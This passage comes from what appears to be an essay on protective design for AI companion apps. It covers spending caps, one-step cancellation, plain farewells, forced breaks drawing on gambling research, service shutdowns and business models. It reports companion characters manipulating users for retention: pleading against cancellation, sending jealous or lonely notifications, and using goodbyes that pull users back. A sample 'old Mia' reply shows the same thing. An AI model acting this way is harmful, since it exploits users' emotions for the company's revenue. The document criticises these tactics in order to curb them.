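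### Real prices and spending caps

The *Genshin Impact* settlement requires the game to let American players buy draws directly with real money. A companion app could go further and drop its in-app currency, which would also keep users from being left with unspent balances. A company might then sell items in confusing bundles, so the app should show the price of each item and the total the user has spent that month.

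A spending cap would limit the damage even when someone understands the prices and wants to keep paying. The best evidence on caps comes from online gambling, where companies record every transaction. That evidence suggests that asking people to set their own limits is not enough.

In *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019) followed 4,328 new customers of a Finnish gambling site who mainly played slots. The site randomly assigned each customer to see no prompt or to see a prompt to set a deposit limit, shown at registration, just before their first deposit or just after it. Of those prompted at registration, 45% set a limit, compared with 6.5% of those not prompted.

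Over 90 days, however, people who saw a prompt lost about as much money as people who didn't, and the same was true among the most active tenth of players. Customers chose their own limits and could raise or remove them after a seven-day wait. Roughly a third of those who set a limit did so. When customers reached their limit, the site's message included a link for changing it.

Few people set limits without a prompt, and some prompts lead few more to do so. The review *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes a study in which users of Australian betting sites received messages about limits. Of the people who received a message, 0.71% set a limit, compared with 0.08% of the people who received none.

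A cap set by the company avoids this problem but can be too high to matter. The betting company bwin limited how much its customers could deposit. *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* (Broda, LaPlante and colleagues, 2008) found that only 160 of 47,000 subscribers exceeded the limits in two years, and that the gambling of those 160 was slightly worse afterwards.

Norway's national gambling operator, Norsk Tipping, caps each customer's online losses at about $1,000 a month. *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* reports that the operator's heaviest gamblers usually reach the cap early in the month and return when the next month begins. The cap limits their losses but concentrates their gambling in a few days. A weekly cap would spread their spending more evenly.

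For a companion app with a $15 subscription, a sensible default spending cap might be $30 a month. Users could lower the cap immediately but would have to wait a week to raise it, and the character would have no access to information about it. The cap would have to cover purchases on the company's website as well as in the app. It still could not stop someone from spending more on a rival companion, and it would annoy adults who can afford an expensive hobby.

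### Canceling and saying goodbye

Users should be able to cancel in one step, on a page where the character doesn't appear. Nomi's plea showed that a character can still beg when the app has a clear way to unsubscribe, so an app also needs a plain goodbye. If a user tells the character she wants to cancel, the app should show her the cancel button before the model writes anything.

A limit on emotional appeals during cancellation would also have to cover messages sent afterward. Otherwise, a company could comply and then email a former user about how much the character misses her. Some people would cancel by accident or in a bad mood, so the app should keep their conversations for a while and let them return easily.

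A plain goodbye is a short reply that acknowledges the user is leaving, without asking questions, raising a new subject or giving a reason to hurry back. The app can enforce this by choosing from approved farewells when it detects a goodbye, or by offering a button that closes the conversation without generating a reply. The button is more reliable because it does not depend on software recognizing what the user means.

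Even a friendly farewell can be designed to bring a user back. Chen and Hiniker describe a companion that told a student to enjoy his day and said it wanted to hear that night how everything had gone. A human girlfriend might say the same, but a product that says it every morning gives the student a daily commitment to return. A strict rule against such farewells would make some conversations feel colder, and a company could still make the same request just before the user was likely to leave.

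The rule needs one exception, for goodbyes that suggest the user may be thinking of suicide. The app has to respond to these with help, even if that prolongs the conversation.

### Messages while the user is away

An app could also promise that the character will never say it is lonely while the user is away. This would rule out diary entries about how long the day felt without the user, and jealous notifications like those Character.AI sent one of the women in Chen and Hiniker's study. The character would also not mention the absence when the user returned.

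Banning only messages that express loneliness would be too narrow, because "You'll never guess what I found today" could also bring people back by making them curious. A simpler rule would ban all messages in the character's voice unless the user has scheduled them. Someone who lives alone could still schedule a greeting for eight every morning. Notifications would be off until the user turned them on, whereas Rauh and colleagues criticized a default that had them on.

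Some users will imagine that a silent character is suffering. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests that the character could reassure them by saying "I don't experience distress when offline." Because people disagree about whether language models feel anything, a company might prefer to describe how its software works. If its model runs only when a user sends a message, the app can truthfully say that the character is not waiting between conversations.

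### Reminders and time limits

Gambling companies have tested forced breaks on a large scale. Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2023), in *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, studied 23,234 Norsk Tipping customers. After an hour of continuous play, a message interrupted customers for 90 seconds, 5 minutes or 15 minutes, depending on their randomly assigned group. Most groups also got a logout button.

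The longer the break, the longer people waited after it ended to resume gambling. Among those who usually resumed fastest, a 15-minute break lengthened the typical wait of about 10 seconds by roughly three minutes, an increase of 1,863%. For slower gamblers, the wait rose from less than a minute and a half to about 15 minutes.

Most of the effect disappeared once everyone returned to 90-second breaks. Only people who had received more than nine long breaks still waited noticeably longer, by 60% to 66%. An earlier analysis of the experiment found that breaks did not change how much people bet when they resumed. Telling them how much they had won or lost made no difference either.

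People interacted with the message more often when it included the logout button, and those who used the button took the longest breaks from gambling. The second result is weaker evidence that the button helped, because people who logged out may already have wanted to stop. About 97% of each group gambled again after the experiment, so the longer breaks do not seem to have driven customers away.

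Breaks can also backfire. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* describes an earlier study of 7,190 Norwegian video lottery players, in which people spent more in the 24 hours after a forced 90-second break. But the comparison group had stopped before the hour was up, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

These results suggest that a companion app should interrupt long sessions with a real pause and an easy way to leave, rather than rely on a notice that people can dismiss at once. But conversation differs from gambling, and a forced break could hurt someone in the middle of describing a bad day. The app could give a few minutes' warning and let the user postpone the break once. It should never charge users to skip the break, the way free-to-play games charge players to skip timers.

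### When a service closes

Users need notice when a company plans to close a service or replace a character's model. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* recommends that companies publish a closing plan when they launch. The plan could include a file format that other services can read, insurance that pays to keep the servers running, or a binding promise to release the code or hand the service to someone else. Companies would have to arrange the money in advance, because a bankrupt company may have none to spare.

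Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, examined how people on five Reddit forums described losing a companion. People who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find closure more easily than those whose companion a company had changed or removed. But those who chose to leave were probably readier to do so, so a better way to end the relationship would not necessarily give everyone the same closure.

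People who thought a change to a character was reversible often kept trying to repair the character. One described being "addicted" to a "cyclical sequence of pain". Some tried moving old conversations to another service, so exporting memories may help some people but keep others from accepting the loss. Export should still be required, because without it users depend completely on one company. The company should also state exactly what will end and on what date, so that nobody waits for the old character to come back.

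During the notice period, the company should refund unused currency and stop selling anything new, so that it can't use the closing date to sell people a last memory.

An ending can also be part of the character's story. Some later Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and left home instead of dying. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* recommends this as a model because the creature leaves as a result of good care, so its owner has nothing to feel guilty about.

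Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed sample screens for a companion with a similar life cycle. They drew it as a cloud, which people expect to disperse. When a user has made progress, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app invites her to think about finishing. The companion tells her that she will take what she practiced with her.

These designs are examples for developers to discuss. A happy departure could still feel like a rejection to a user in love with the character, so letting the user decide when the story ends would be safer. The company should not use the ending to sell the user a new character.

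### Two sets of design advice

Chen and Hiniker base their advice on what young adults told them about romances with AI. They recommend that a companion behave like a good partner by accepting a breakup gracefully, matching the user's level of intimacy instead of always increasing it, and leaving room for their life outside the relationship.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* is stricter about displays of need. It recommends that companions avoid expressing any vulnerability, fear or suffering by default. It also recommends that companies watch for signs of harm, such as users withdrawing from other people or making large sacrifices for a character.

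The two approaches could lead to different replies when the user herself is needy. If she says she can't live without her companion, a companion that matches her intimacy might say the same thing back. Under the stricter advice, it would reply warmly without claiming to depend on her, which seems better when the company that owns it earns money from her.

The stricter advice also has weaknesses. One of its sample replies to a user who is going out is "Enjoy your time with friends! I'll be here when you get back." Chen and Hiniker list promises of constant presence among the behaviors that foster co-dependency. Without its second sentence, the reply would be consistent with both the advice and their list.

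*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* also suggests that a companion could respond to abuse with a temporary timeout and become less engaged until the user makes amends. This might teach better manners, but on an app like BIMOBIMO the user could end up paying for the messages she needs to apologize, and an app should never charge extra for making up.

The paper's exception for AI pets meant to elicit care is reasonable because some people may benefit from caring for them, as the teenagers in the breakfast experiment seemed to. A shared pet might also bring people together. The app Pengu tries to do this by having two people look after one pet.

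The exception for virtual pets should allow a company to simulate a pet's hunger but not to sell food for it. The company should also have to show that the product benefits users before it can use the exception. Otherwise, it could get the exception for a clingy AI girlfriend by calling the product a pet.

The paper makes a second possible exception for systems that their designers believe deserve moral protection. That belief might justify letting a character express distress, but it would make charging to relieve that distress even worse, because the company would be demanding payment to stop suffering it believed was real.

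### Changing the business model

Each of these limits leaves the company with a reason to find a new tactic. Changing how it earns money could weaken that reason.

A flat monthly fee is the simplest change. If a user pays $15 no matter how much she talks, every additional reply costs the company money and earns it nothing, but the company still wants her to renew. A prepaid six-month term that ends automatically would reduce the number of renewals, though the company would have a strong reason to make the character especially charming near the end. Flat fees therefore work best with a ban on using the character to sell.

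*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* argues that a company's legal form, performance targets and hiring could greatly affect whether it builds a responsible companion. Flourish, the public benefit corporation whose app used no manipulative farewells, is an encouraging example, but it is only one company. A team that earns bonuses for retention will probably pursue retention, whatever the company says its purpose is.

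A nonprofit has no owners seeking profits, but it still has to pay for computing. If donors judge it by its number of active users, it may have much the same financial reason as a business to keep people using its companion.

In clinical care, a health service or insurer could pay for a course of treatment with a planned end. The paper suggests that, by the standards of therapy, encouraging dependence could count as malpractice. This clinical approach might suit someone who wants help with social anxiety, but it would not suit an adult who enjoys an AI romance and does not consider herself a patient.

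Legislators could instead impose a duty of loyalty, which would require companies to put the user's interests first, similar to a lawyer's duty to a client. If a company's records showed that a certain kind of message raised renewals mainly among people who later regretted paying, the company would have to stop sending such messages, even if they weren't on any list of banned techniques.

A duty of loyalty could cover tactics that nobody has thought of yet, but it would be vague. Companies would argue that users wanted the messages, and a regulator would need internal records to prove otherwise. The specific limits are easier to enforce, so the duty would be more useful as an addition to them than as a replacement.

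### A renewal screen and a farewell

Imagine an app whose character is called Mia. Its renewal screen combines several practices that inspectors have found in real apps. Mia looks out sadly from behind the text, the price is 1,500 gems, and a large "Keep Mia close" button sits above a tiny "X". The redesigned screen does not show Mia at all:

> Your subscription ends on June 30. Another month costs $15. If you let it end, you can read and download your conversations for free until September 30. You have spent $15 in this app this month, and your monthly limit is $30.

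Two buttons of the same size, "Renew for one month" and "Let it end", appear below the text. If the user does nothing, the subscription ends. Some people will forget to renew and lose access for a day or two, but they can restore it with one tap and nothing will have disappeared.

The farewell needs less revision. The user writes that she is going to bed because she has a job interview in the morning. The old version of Mia replies, "Already? Before you go, there's something I have to tell you." The new version replies, "Good night, and good luck with the interview."

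The app then closes the conversation and sends nothing until the user opens it again, unless she has scheduled a message. If the user comes back a week later, Mia does not mention the gap. If the user says she is leaving for good, the app shows her how to cancel, download her conversations or delete them, and Mia wishes her well. Because the model receives no billing information, Mia's goodbye cannot depend on whether the user pays.
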